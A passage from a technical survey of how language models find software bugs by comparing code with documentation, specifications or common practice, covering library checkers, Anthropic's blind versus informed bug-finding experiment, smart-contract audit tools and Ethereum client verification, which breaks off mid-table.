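Lee and colleagues compared METAMON only with reduced versions of itself, and they report no bugs that developers confirmed. They also examined the 21 wrong results that it had most confidently accepted. Sixteen came from poor reasoning by GPT-3.5, which in one case accepted that a half is less than a third. That model is now very old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

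### Conditions on a function's result

*SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2026) uses a model to turn documentation into a postcondition, a condition that must hold when the function returns. For example, one Commons Lang function is meant to "consume a quoted string", which means reading the string and moving past it. Because of a past bug, the function sometimes returned text that looked right but didn't advance the reading position. The generated postcondition checks that the position is higher after the call than before it.

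SpecProbe inserts the condition into the function and runs the project's existing tests. This checks the condition only on the inputs the function receives during those tests, whereas a machine-checked proof would cover all inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested SpecProbe on 726 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of faulty Java programs and their repaired versions. For each function the repair changed, a model wrote ten conditions, and a bug counted as revealed if at least one condition failed on the faulty version and held on the repaired one. SpecProbe's own small model, trained on about 1,500 examples, revealed 80 bugs. GPT-4o revealed 88, compared with 57 when it used an earlier method that couldn't save values from before the call. The much newer GPT-5.5 revealed 233, or 32%.

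These figures overstate what a developer could expect when looking for unknown bugs. The repaired code shows which of the ten conditions to trust, but a developer would have that code only after fixing the bug. Each bug also came with a failing test and a known location. In this setting, SpecProbe is more useful for diagnosis than for detection, because for 76 of the 80 bugs the failing test's error trace didn't mention the function that needed repair.

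Zhang and colleagues also tried their small model on 500 randomly chosen functions that the repairs had not touched, with one condition per function. The tests violated 94 of the conditions. On inspection, 84 of these were false alarms, seven involved ambiguous documentation and three were clear mismatches. They therefore recommend SpecProbe for functions already under suspicion, not for whole projects. They report no new bugs that developers confirmed.

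Many of the bad conditions were stricter than the documentation, for instance requiring an exact value where the documentation specified only a range or a relation. The model could also write a condition that contradicted a sentence it had interpreted correctly. For example, the documentation of `toLocale` says that the function returns null when given null. The model's reasoning included this fact early on and continued for thousands of words, but the chosen condition prohibited a null result.

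### Reading and running compared

A failed test gives a developer a specific input and result to check. It shows what the code does, which is often hard to tell by reading, as with `startsWithAny`, but not what the documentation means. If the model misreads a sentence, the test will be based on that misreading, and its failure will look just as convincing as one caused by a real mismatch.

Omissions also cause problems for checks that run tests. When the documentation doesn't specify a result, the model has to guess what the test should expect. CASCADE's tests sometimes expected one type of error for invalid input when the code reasonably raised another. Kiecker and colleagues treated these cases as gaps in the documentation and did not report them.

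Direct reading can check statements that are hard or impossible to test. About 23% of the individual mismatches that DocPrism correctly identified concerned things like parameter lists, types, names and unused variables, and most of these mismatches wouldn't cause a test of the function's behaviour to fail. Reading also works on code that won't run. Kiecker and colleagues dropped a third of the mismatches they found because they couldn't get the old projects to build, and 119 of SpecProbe's 500 conditions never produced a usable result.

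The tools also found mismatches at very different rates, with DocPrism finding them in 11% of functions and CASCADE in 0.4%. Low recall and CASCADE's restriction to behaviour that tests can expose explain part of the difference. The projects and the researchers' standards also differed. For the same reasons, DocPrism's 63% precision on ordinary code and CASCADE's 41% don't show that reading code is a more reliable way to find mismatches than running it.

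The comparison in Kiecker and colleagues' table is fairer because the same model read the documentation in one case and wrote tests from it in the other. On the realistic set, running the tests raised precision to 39%, from a best of 20% for reading, but recall fell from 46% to 21%. However, the reading prompts did not take DocPrism's form, and nobody has published a test of DocPrism and CASCADE on the same functions.

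Most of these results come from outdated models. GPT-5.5's score in the SpecProbe experiment suggests that newer models are much better at turning documentation into useful conditions. It is less clear whether they also raise fewer false alarms on ordinary library code, because the test on 500 random functions used only the small model.

### Fault codes in cars

Evidence from industry is scarcer, but in *Detecting DTC Requirement-Implementation Inconsistencies Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested 89 C functions from a car-parts supplier. These functions decide when a car should record a fault code, such as the one for losing contact with the brake controller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each function as a structured requirement, compared it with the official one field by field, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. For example, it could notice that a check was enabled above 90 degrees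 in the requirement but above 95 in the code. The company's experts confirmed mismatches in all three functions that scored below 0.6 and in 14 of the 31 that scored from 0.6 to 0.75, and found none in the other 55. The paper reports a precision of over 75% for the 0.6 to 0.75 group, but 14 of 31 is 45%. The researchers also chose the 0.6 threshold after seeing the results for the same 89 functions, so it may not work as well elsewhere. Their early attempts failed because the code and the requirements used different names for the same things. Replacing abbreviations such as `LRCF_MOD_STR` with "left radar config module started", and explaining the company's terms in the prompt, helped far more than switching to a newer model.

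## The same bugs with and without the violated rule stated

In every experiment described so far, the model had some text to compare with the code, such as a task description or a Javadoc comment. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, measures how much such a text helps. Claude searched the same programs for the same 21 bugs in two settings. In the "blind" setting it had only the source code, and in the "informed" setting it also had a statement of the invariant that the bug violated. By reviewing the code, it found 11 of the bugs in the blind setting and 20 in the informed one.

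### Twenty-one old bugs

All the bugs came from open-source projects, which disclosed them between 2016 and 2026 and have since fixed them. Nine were in SQLite, a database engine, and eight were in image-png, a library that reads and writes PNG images. Three were in zstd and one was in Brotli, both of which compress data.

According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers gave the model the unpatched code, and the model submitted inputs meant to expose a bug. A bug counted as found if the unpatched and patched programs returned a different value or output for at least one of those inputs. Suppose the library from the earlier example patched `late_fee` by adding the missing 5-euro maximum. For a 30-year-old whose book is 40 days late, the unpatched function returns 8 euros and the patched one returns 5, so this input would count.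 If the book were 20 days late, the input would not count because both functions return 4 euros.

The patched program is therefore the bug oracle. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) calls comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms. The example there is an old bug in a Rust text-search library that made one pattern match only a "b" in "zabb" instead of the whole word. Claude had no right answer to compare with during its search, because scoring took place after each run.

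Each method ran three times per bug, and a bug counted as found if at least one run found it. Someone who runs a method only once should expect to find fewer bugs. For example, a method with a 40% chance of finding a bug in one run has a 78% chance of finding it at least once in three independent runs.

### Four ways of searching

A small example makes the four methods easier to compare. Suppose the model is given the rule that no late fee exceeds 5 euros and has to find an input that makes `late_fee` break it.

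In an agentic code review, the model reads the function as a human reviewer would, notices that nothing limits the fee, and tries the case of a book 40 days late.

For an informal correctness proof, the model instead tries to show that the rule holds for every possible input. The fee starts at 20 cents times the number of days, which is at most 5 euros for the first 25 days. After that, the proof works only if a line of code caps the fee, and there isn't one. Members over 65 pay half, so for them the proof fails after 50 days. The step that fails shows which inputs to try. The proof is "informal" because the model writes it in ordinary mathematical prose and no program checks it. Formal proofs are a separate line of work, which includes Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) and is discussed later in connection with cryptographic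 code.

In model-assisted fuzzing, the model turns the rule into a check that the fee is at most 5, and a fuzzer tries many inputs, looking for one that fails. This would work immediately on `late_fee`, since any book more than 50 days late fails the check, whatever the member's age. It works less well when only a rare combination of conditions triggers the bug. According to MIT lecture notes, fuzzers do well when they can approach a target gradually, for instance by reaching more of the code with each step, but are unlikely to guess an input that must match one exact, unpredictable value.

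Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of actual values. If the number of days is an unknown *d*, the fee is 0.20 × *d*, and a solver looks for a value of *d* that makes this more than 5. In the model-driven version, a language model directs the search. The solver's answers are exact, but every branch can double the number of paths, so a large program soon has too many to consider.

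### Results with Claude Mythos 5

The main comparison used Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms, and Mythos is the one with looser safeguards on cybersecurity work. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026).

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found with the violated rule |
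|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, gives symbolic execution a score of 13 in the informed setting. According to Pogorelec, the model found 13 bugs in that trial by reading the source code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

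Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best. The gap between the two reading methods and the two automated ones is large enough to support this, at least for logic bugs. Code review and proofs differ by only three bugs in one setting and one in the other, which is too little to rank them. The sample is also narrow, because 17 of the 21 bugs come from two projects.

Fuzzing does much better when a crash or a similar signal can reveal the bug. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, a system based on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37. Only a quarter of the specific bugs were found by both tools, although separate experiments put the share that both could find at about 60%. Groß recommends using both.

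### Older and newer models

Anthropic also ran the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Opus 4.5 found five, compared with 11 for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2 was released little more than a year after Sonnet 4.5, though Sonnet 4.5 was also smaller than the best model of its time.

Some of this improvement may come from contamination, since the bugs and their fixes are public and a newer model is more likely to have seen them in training. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any source code. Antipov reports that the newer models remembered some of them. This check can miss contamination, because a model that can't describe a bug without the code may still recognise it when shown the code.

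Contamination is a smaller problem for the comparison between the blind and informed settings, since the same model ran in both. If Mythos 5 had memorized some of the bugs in training, its blind score would have been higher and the benefit of the rule would have looked smaller. But the rule might also have prompted it to recall a bug report that it would not otherwise have connected with the code.

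### What the supplied rule tells the model

Stating the violated rule helped the proofs most, raising their score from 8 to 21. A proof needs a statement to prove, and in the blind setting the model had to infer one from the code. A real program has many possible invariants, and if the model picks one that the code satisfies, its proof can be sound and still miss the bug.

However, the researchers gave the model more help than a specification would, because they supplied the one invariant that they knew the program violated. Like a specification, the invariant described correct behaviour, but it also strongly suggested that the rule was broken and which part of the program to examine. A reviewer who is told only that no late fee may exceed 5 euros will go straight to the fee calculation and skip the card suspension. matklad similarly concedes that, in the text-search example, writing a fuzzer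 that finds a bug is weak evidence for fuzzing when the author already knew about the bug.

A real specification has many clauses, and the code satisfies most of them. Suppose a document has 200 clauses and the code violates two. Checking each clause three times, as in the experiment, takes 600 runs, and 594 of them have no violation to find. Every run in the informed setting had one, so the results can't show whether the model would recognise correct code or keep producing doubtful counterexamples. The model also didn't have to pick the relevant sentence out of a long document or cope with wording as vague as that of the documentation in the previous section.

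The blind scores are also hard to interpret because the old versions of these programs contained many other bugs. Across all the models and methods, the researchers counted 316 distinct bugs besides the 21 in the benchmark. In the blind setting, an agent that found one of these instead of the benchmark bug scored nothing. Some of the rise from 11 to 20 may therefore come from pointing the model at the right bug rather than from telling it what the program should do. A third setting that named the faulty function but not the rule would help separate the two effects.

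Even with these reservations, the informed scores show that Mythos 5 could follow the code well enough to trigger nearly all of the bugs. It probably missed bugs in the blind setting mainly because it didn't know what to check. A study of Ethereum client software, covered later, had the same problem when properties were missing from its list.

### New bugs and the rules they broke

Anthropic also used the two reading methods to look for unknown bugs in current software. Because the bugs were unknown, nobody could tell the model which rule was broken, and it could not have memorised the answers. Code review found the bugs in Caliptra and macOS, and attempted proofs found those in the Linux eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler.

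Caliptra is an open-source security component for chips. Among other things, it checks firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, before the chip runs it. The rule is that the chip must run the same firmware that passed the check. The bug allowed the firmware to be replaced between the check and the loading, and the developers have fixed it.

The macOS flaw was in a helper program that runs with full administrator rights on behalf of the Finder, the Mac's file browser. An ordinary user should not be able to change who owns the system's files, but this program let any local user do so and then take control of the computer. Apple attributed the flaw to a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations, and fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6. Antipov notes that new hardware protections for memory do not prevent this kind of bug from being exploited.

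The Caliptra and macOS bugs both depend on timing. The benchmark's scoring method would work poorly on such bugs, because it requires an input that reliably makes two versions of a program behave differently. The 21 old bugs therefore represent only some of the logic bugs that matter in practice.

eBPF lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. A mistake there could expose the whole machine, so a verifier examines each program once, when it is loaded. Its rule is to reject any program that might access memory it shouldn't. Yu (2026), in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, explains that it does this by tracking the range of values each variable could hold, and gives an early example of how that can go wrong. In 2016, the verifier kept a single range for each variable, although the same bits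 can stand for either a negative number or a huge positive one. After two comparisons, it could conclude that a variable was 0 or 1 when it was actually −8, and approve a write to the wrong place in memory. The developers corrected this in 2017 by tracking the two readings separately.

When Claude tried to prove that the current verifier follows its rule, the failed proofs revealed more than 100 violations. One had been there since 2020. The verifier had established that a pointer (a memory address) could not be zero, and wrongly applied this fact to a comparison of only 32 of the pointer's bits. Those bits can all be zero even when the full address is not. The verifier could therefore approve a dangerous memory read, which a local user could exploit to gain extra privileges. The kernel's developers have patched this bug and are working through the other reports.

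Rust guarantees that code without the keyword `unsafe` will never access invalid memory, and the compiler is supposed to reject code that would. Claude found several dozen violations of Rust's type-safety rules, including a short program that the compiler accepts even though it reads freed memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this bug dates from April 2019 and was still open on 3 December. About 178 similar issues are also open, so the compiler's developers already knew that it did not fully enforce the guarantee. Anthropic describes its Rust findings as bugs, not security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026), which covers separate work at Microsoft, describes an AI system that found violations of the same guarantee in Rust's standard library.

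The eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler are unusually good targets for this method. Each has a central safety rule that fits in a sentence and applies to much of its code, so researchers can tell the model what to prove without telling it where the code breaks the rule. This is closer to checking a real specification than the informed setting was. But most programs follow many smaller rules, like the library's discount and maximum fee, that no single sentence covers.

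### False alarms

The 21-bug experiment does not measure precision. A run could submit up to 1,000 inputs and succeeded if at least one worked. Over three runs for each of 21 bugs, a method could submit 63,000 inputs and get a perfect score with only 21 successful ones. The researchers also assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule, but with so many attempts, the model could sometimes have succeeded by luck or for the wrong reason.

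This test is stricter in one way than the experiments on short programs, because a model got credit only if it supplied an input that made the code misbehave. In those experiments, a model could get credit for answering NO without identifying the defect.

An input that failed to expose the benchmark bug may still have exposed one of the 316 others, so it was not necessarily a false alarm either. Of those 316, 189 were already known or fixed, which is good evidence that they were real. Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127 to the developers, who may not accept them all. Calculating precision would also require the number of reports that turned out to be wrong.

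The benchmark also tested models only on unpatched code, which always contained a bug, so it could not measure false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises the same concern about other bug-finding results from Mythos. Independent researchers testing similar models found that a system that detects nearly every real bug may also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in code that has already been fixed. Giving a model the patched program and the same rule would show how often this happens.

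An earlier project at Anthropic did estimate precision. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran the agent mentioned earlier, which infers what functions should do from their names and comments, on more than 100 Python packages. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent tested the inferred properties on many generated inputs and produced 984 bug reports. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. They then wrote a scoring guide based on what they had learned and had the model rank all the reports. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid. Their model is now old, and they did not pick the 50 reports at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to what Mythos would do.

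Two of their reports show why inferred rules need checking. In one, the agent tested whether NumPy's function for sampling from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive values, always returns a positive number. It sometimes returned a negative one, and the maintainers accepted a fix. In the other, the agent found that python-dateutil's `easter()` function, when set to the Julian calendar, gave dates that were not Sundays for some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ. Running the code confirmed the agent's observation in both cases, but only the maintainers could say whether `easter()` should always return a Sunday in that setting.

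The need for human judgement also slowed the Rust work. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked developers who were to confirm the compiler bug before he filed it. More possible bugs are waiting for the same check because he does not want to flood the project with poor reports.

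## Smart contracts checked against project documents and stated properties

In Anthropic's informed setting, people who already knew the bug supplied the rule it broke. Someone reviewing a new smart contract has to get the rules elsewhere. Researchers have tried three sources: the project's own documents, properties a person writes for the contract, and the checks that similar contracts usually make.

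### The project's own documents

*DeFiAligner* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to check smart contracts against project documents. It presents a tool of the same name for decentralised finance, in which smart contracts do the work of exchanges and lenders. Many users rely on a project's documents because they can't read its code. More than 99% of Ethereum contracts have no published source code, only the compiled bytecode that runs on the blockchain.

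Language models read bytecode poorly, so DeFiAligner first turns it into formulas by symbolic execution, as in the earlier `late_fee` example. It follows each branch, including calls to other contracts, and drops paths that fail or leave every balance unchanged. For each remaining path, it records how the balances change and under what conditions. If a token charges 5% on sales, for instance, one path would show the seller losing *a* tokens and the buyer gaining only 0.95 × *a*. The model gets these formulas along with the documents and looks for documented behaviour that the code doesn't implement, behaviour that the documents leave out, and rules that differ between the two.

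The first test used 92 malicious tokens and 27 normal ones. One malicious token, UNISWAP2.0, imitated the token of the Uniswap exchange, but its code charged trading fees and let the owner block specific people from trading. DeFiAligner with GPT-4 had a recall of 92% and a precision of 97%, which means about three false alarms on the 27 normal tokens. If one token in ten were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 50%.

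Gan and colleagues had trouble getting complete documents for each token, so they instead compared all the tokens with the documentation of ERC-20, the general standard for Ethereum tokens. A token that charges a 2% fee departs from that text even if its developers openly announce the fee.

The second dataset had 20 scams whose developers promised automatic trading profits but wrote code that sent users' money to the developers. DeFiAligner flagged 18 and crashed on the other two, for a recall of 90%. Precision can't be measured because the dataset had no honest projects. The scams were also easy to recognise, since on every path money left the user and none came back, and even GPT-3.5 caught all 18.

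A third test covered only the exchange Uranium Finance, which lost more than $50 million in 2021. The exchange held pairs of tokens, and after each trade its code had to check that the product of the two balances had not fallen. Fees aside, the code multiplied each new balance by 10,000 but the old product by only 1,000². This made the new product 100 times too large in the comparison, so a trade could pass the check even if it cut the product to a hundredth of its old value. DeFiAligner detected the mismatch with GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not with GPT-3.5. The models' training data may have included accounts of the theft.

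*Hyperion* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) checks contracts against the projects' own words. A language model picks out the promises on an app's website, such as its fee, reward rate or maximum token supply. Symbolic execution extracts the corresponding facts from the contract's bytecode, and fixed rules compare the two. The developers of Baby BNB Tiger, for example, promised to lock up certain funds for five years, but the contract let its owner change the period.

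On 54 apps, Hyperion had a recall of 84% and a precision of 92%, but Yang and colleagues had used the same apps to define the seven kinds of mismatch it looks for. Hyperion also flagged 459 of 835 other apps, and its precision on a sample of those was again 92%.

Some of the seven kinds are omissions, such as a fee that the website doesn't mention or an owner's undisclosed power to withdraw users' money. DocPrism, the tool for library documentation, discards omissions because most of them don't matter to programmers, but they matter a great deal to investors. Hyperion can report them because it checks only a few facts about money and control.

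### Asking for evidence of each action

*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later tested DeFiAligner's way of questioning the model on descriptions of proposals in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO vote on each proposal, and if it passes, the blockchain runs the attached code. Most voters read only the description. In one case, the description proposed moving about 4 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet, but the code sent about 12.6 trillion to an address that the proposer controlled.

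Cai and colleagues simulate each proposal to list the actions its code performs. The model must then quote the words in the description that justify each action, and any action without such words counts as a mismatch. Using GPT-4o, they compared this approach with other prompts on 144 proposals they had labelled by hand.

| What the prompt asked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code does anything hidden or malicious | 61% | 47% |
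| Any mismatch of several defined types, as in DeFiAligner | 63% | 93% |
| A supporting quotation for each action | 84% | 83% |
| The same, with specific details required for risky actions | 79% | 100% |

Judging from the recall figures, 88 of the 144 proposals had a mismatch, so a checker that flagged every proposal would have had a precision of 61%. The DeFiAligner-style prompt's precision was barely higher. The model received a list of actions instead of DeFiAligner's formulas, so this tested only the prompt.

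Asking for quotations raised recall for all eight models tested, which came from three companies. Claude Fable 5 found 35% of the mismatches when asked directly and 86% when it had to quote. Precision with quotations ranged from 61% to 85%, and newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 reached 99% recall at 61% precision, which means it flagged nearly every proposal.

Cai and colleagues then ran their full system on 3,864 past proposals, 893 of them with a mismatch, and measured 98% recall and 82% precision. The false alarms came mostly from honest proposals whose descriptions were too vague to justify the code. Voters hadn't known exactly what they were approving in these cases, so a warning might still have been useful.

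### Properties that a person states

Vagueness is less of a problem if someone writes down exactly what the contract must do. Besides the comparison with Certora's reports described earlier, Bartoletti and colleagues tested models on properties worded as precisely as they could manage. They used five contracts: a bank, a vault, a bet on a token's price, a payment splitter and a simplified lending service. The contracts' average lengths ranged from 28 to 303 lines. They wrote 159 properties and prepared 63 versions of the contracts, most of them with a deliberate error or a change in behaviour.

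Pairing every property with every version of its contract gives 2,034 questions, and the researchers tested 667 of them. The property was violated in about half. They worked out the right answers by hand and left out any they were unsure of. For the two most complex contracts, they also wrote programs that demonstrated the violations.

*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) reports that GPT-5 found a counterexample to the property that a withdrawal from the bank never changes another customer's balance, while the Certora Prover, a leading commercial verification tool, wrongly reported that the property held. The withdrawal code reduces only the caller's balance, but the caller can itself be a contract, whose code runs when the money arrives. That code can trigger a deposit by a second contract, which changes another customer's balance before the withdrawal has finished.

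Overall, GPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 63% correctly. GPT-5's lowest score was 86%, on the payment splitter. With violations counted as the positive result, as elsewhere in this report, GPT-5 had 91% recall and 93% precision. It reported violations of 24 of the 326 properties that held. If only one property in ten were violated, the same error rates would give a precision of about 58%.

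The researchers also examined GPT-5's explanations for 273 of its correct answers. Only two contained logical errors, but about one in ten left out a necessary step or assumption.

They also compared GPT-5 with the Certora Prover and with SolCMC, a checker that comes with the compiler for Solidity, the main smart contract language. Both checkers need each property written in formal notation, and neither can express all of the properties.

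| Tool | Share of questions it could express | Its accuracy on those | GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolCMC | 38% | 81% | 90% |
| Certora Prover | 74% | 77% | 91% |

SolCMC reached no verdict on 48 of its 254 questions, and its accuracy excludes them. Formal tools can be wrong because they simplify how Solidity behaves. The Certora Prover, for instance, checks situations that can never arise in practice, so it reports violations that can't happen. The researchers had to add assumptions and hints before it could confirm some true properties. GPT-5 did equally well on properties the tools could not express, such as whether a user can always get their money out.

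The comparison with Certora's reports covered 25 properties of Safe, a digital wallet, and 47 of infiniFi, a savings protocol. The contracts run to thousands of lines, so nobody could establish the correct answer for every property, and there is no accuracy figure. Apart from the 12 faulty descriptions covered earlier, the most striking disagreement was over six Safe properties, which GPT-5 correctly classified as violated by the original contract. Certora had analysed a modified contract that could not run other contracts' code as its own, and had not mentioned this in its report.

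GPT-5 also missed three violations that Certora had found. It found two of them after the researchers told it to "pay attention to hooks", which are functions that run automatically at set points. The researchers already knew where the violations were when they gave this hint, as Anthropic's researchers did in the informed setting. GPT-5 also made arithmetic errors with numbers in scientific notation.

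GPT-5 can be wrong when it says a contract violates a property, so Bartoletti and Lipparini built Neuroforger to confirm violations by running tests. A person writes the property as a test with blanks, and GPT-5 fills them with values, transactions or whole contracts intended to break the property. The tool runs the completed test and reports a violation only if one occurs. On versions of the bank contract, it demonstrated 48 of 52 violations and made no false reports. Failing to find a violation does not prove that the property holds, and the researchers left out five of the bank's 27 properties that were hard or impossible to write in this form.

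The guarantee also covers only the formal version of the property. If the person who writes it misunderstands the project's requirements, Neuroforger can produce a valid demonstration of a violation that doesn't matter to the project. Writing properties takes skill and time, so other researchers extract them automatically from existing texts, as in the work on Ethereum's protocol standard covered next.

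### The practice of other contracts

The third source requires no text from the project. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *LogicScan* that contracts which have handled large sums for years contain most of the checks that such contracts need. If several of them perform the same check before a certain operation and a new contract doesn't, the new one may have a bug.

The main example is Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in 2023. Borrowers put up tokens as collateral. One function let them donate tokens to the service's reserves without checking that the remaining collateral still covered their loan. Another lending contract makes this check whenever a user withdraws collateral. Donating and withdrawing serve different purposes, but both reduce the collateral, so the same rule should apply.

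To collect such rules, Gao and colleagues started with 817,772 Ethereum contracts and kept the 43,749 that were among the oldest and most used. A small language model describes the purpose of each public function and lists the checks the function makes. To guard against invented checks, an ordinary program confirms that the number listed matches the number in the code.

For each new function, LogicScan finds the five most similar functions in contracts of the same type and keeps the checks that at least three of them share. A larger model then determines whether the new function performs those checks too. LogicScan also gives this model the other functions that change the same variables, since a check that seems to be missing may be in one of them.

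Gao and colleagues tested LogicScan with GPT-5 on 52 contracts that attackers had exploited, which contained 70 faulty functions. LogicScan found 66 of the faulty functions and raised 19 false alarms, for a recall of 94% and a precision of 78%. GPT-5.2 on its own found 43 and raised 192 false alarms. Both models' training data may have included descriptions of these attacks, but if so, that didn't help GPT-5.2 much. On projects from Code4rena contests, LogicScan's recall was 83% and its precision 66%. The paper's headline F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 85.2% but covers only the exploited contracts; the score over all the data is 77.7%.

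LogicScan also raised 18 false alarms on 200 of the most valuable contracts in use, which the researchers assumed to be free of logic bugs. They report that it flagged 7.1% of the sound functions in these contracts, 12.8% in the exploited ones and 29% in the contest projects. These percentages are hard to interpret, because 19 false alarms at a rate of 12.8% would mean the exploited contracts had about 148 sound functions, fewer than the 192 that GPT-5.2 supposedly flagged there by mistake.

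### Common practice and intent

One objection to checking code against common practice is that common practice reflects what other projects wanted. If most libraries cap their late fees, a tool like LogicScan would flag a library that deliberately chose not to. That difference may not be a mistake, whereas a mismatch between code and its own specification means at least one of the two needs correcting.

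Of LogicScan's 75 false alarms, 38 were for deliberate or harmless departures from the usual design. Another 13 arose because the supposedly missing check was in a function that called the one under review, and seven because Solidity makes the check automatically.

One of the 38 involved a contract for digital collectibles. Owners can authorise someone else to move their tokens, and most such contracts prohibit owners from authorising themselves. This one allowed it, which is harmless and complies with the relevant standard. OpenZeppelin, whose code many token projects reuse, also dropped the prohibition in later versions. Developers of the other contracts had kept an old convention, perhaps by copying it. Agreement among five contracts is weak evidence if their developers all took the check from the same template.

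Gao and colleagues accept that a missing check is a reason to look at the code, not proof of a bug. Their method is most convincing for rules that no project would want to break, such as a lender's rule that borrowers can't give away the collateral for their loans. Developers may never write such a rule down because it seems too obvious, and then comparing the code with the documents can't reveal a violation. A stated property could have exposed Euler's bug, but only if someone had thought to apply it to donations.

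Common practice is much less useful for checking details specific to one project. LogicScan looks for missing checks and doesn't examine arithmetic closely, so it would probably have missed the Uranium bug, where the check was present but used the wrong number. It also can't determine how many tokens developers have promised to issue. The developers of the MILKY token, one of Hyperion's examples, announced a total supply of 250 million, but the contract let its owner create more without limit. Many legitimate tokens have no supply limit, so only the announcement shows that this one should have one.

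The published scores don't show which source works best, because nobody has tried all three on the same contracts. DeFiAligner was tested mostly on scams, the stated properties were tested on small contracts with errors added by hand, and LogicScan did best on bugs that attackers had already exploited.

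## Ethereum client software compared with the protocol specification

The smart contracts in the previous section run on programs called clients. Separate teams write these clients to follow the network specification that Ethereum's developers publish. A reviewer can check a client against the specification or against other clients. The main evidence on checking against the specification comes from SPECA, an AI system that its developers entered in a 2025 audit contest and have since tested twice more on that contest's findings.

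Each computer on the Ethereum network runs two clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client agrees with other computers on which blocks (batches of transactions) belong to the shared record. The contest rules in the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* list five execution clients and six consensus clients, with each one's share of the network. Among consensus clients, Lighthouse had 42%, Prysm 31% and Grandine 0.02%.

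Having many clients limits the damage from a bug. A fault that crashes Prysm, for example, leaves more than two thirds of the network running. But the clients must all follow the same rules. If one accepts a block that the others reject, the network splits, and that client's users continue with a different record from everyone else's. Ethereum treats a block as final only after participants holding two thirds of the deposited funds have voted for it. A fault in a client with more than a third of the network, such as Lighthouse, could therefore stop blocks from becoming final.

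### Errors that clients share

Differential testing can find these disagreements by giving several clients the same input and comparing the results, so that each client serves as a check on the others. Tools such as Fluffy and LOKI have found bugs in Ethereum clients this way. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective*, a list of bugs connected with that upgrade, includes a case in which Prysm disagreed with other clients about a cryptographic check.

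Differential testing can't find an error that every client shares. Suppose three programmers each implement the late-fee rules from the earlier example for a different library. If two write "over 65" and the third correctly writes "65 or over", the programs will calculate different fees for a 65-year-old member, but someone still has to read the rules to learn that the majority is wrong. If all three write "over 65", the fees will match and the comparison won't reveal the error.

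Even programmers who work separately make the same mistakes. Kamba and Sannai (2026) cite a 1986 study in *SPECA* by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which found that independently written programs often fail together. Kamba and Sannai call an error that all the clients share a "semantic blind spot". Checking each client against the specification can reveal one, unless the checker misreads the text in the same way.

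Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*, had already checked ordinary network software against its specifications. Their tool, RFCAudit, works from RFCs, the documents that define most internet standards. A model first summarises every function, file and directory. RFCAudit then takes the RFC one section at a time, uses the summaries to find the relevant code, fetches more code if necessary, and has the model review its own findings. For example, under the RFC for the Babel routing protocol, a router that has lost all its usable routes to a destination must request an update if it still remembers a route that might work again. FRRouting, a widely used routing package, never checked for remembered routes, so a router could stay cut off from the destination.

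RFCAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 83 reports on six protocols. The researchers judged 68 of them correct, a precision of 82%. The correct reports described 47 different bugs, 40 of them new, and developers had confirmed or fixed 20 by the time of the paper. RFCAudit cost an average of about $5 per protocol. GitHub Copilot, using the same model and also given one section at a time, had a precision of 20% on a sample of its reports. Nobody knows how many bugs RFCAudit missed, and it examined only one implementation of each protocol.

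### How SPECA works

SPECA extracts requirements from a specification once and then checks every client against the same list. Kamba and Sannai described an early version in February 2026. Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026), in *Beyond Code Reasoning*, presented the current one in April. It has six steps:

1. SPECA collects the specification documents and indexes them.
2. A model breaks each document into small diagrams of what a program must do, and marks the requirements, which usually contain words such as MUST or SHOULD.
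3. A model turns the requirements into properties, with the help of standard lists of security threats and common programming errors.
4. A code-analysis tool helps link each property to the functions that should enforce it.
5. A model tries to argue that the code satisfies the property, and reports a finding if the argument has a gap.
6. A filter removes findings about code that never runs, attacks that would have to come from a trusted source, and problems outside the scope of the review.

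Each property belongs to one of four types.

| Type | When it must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
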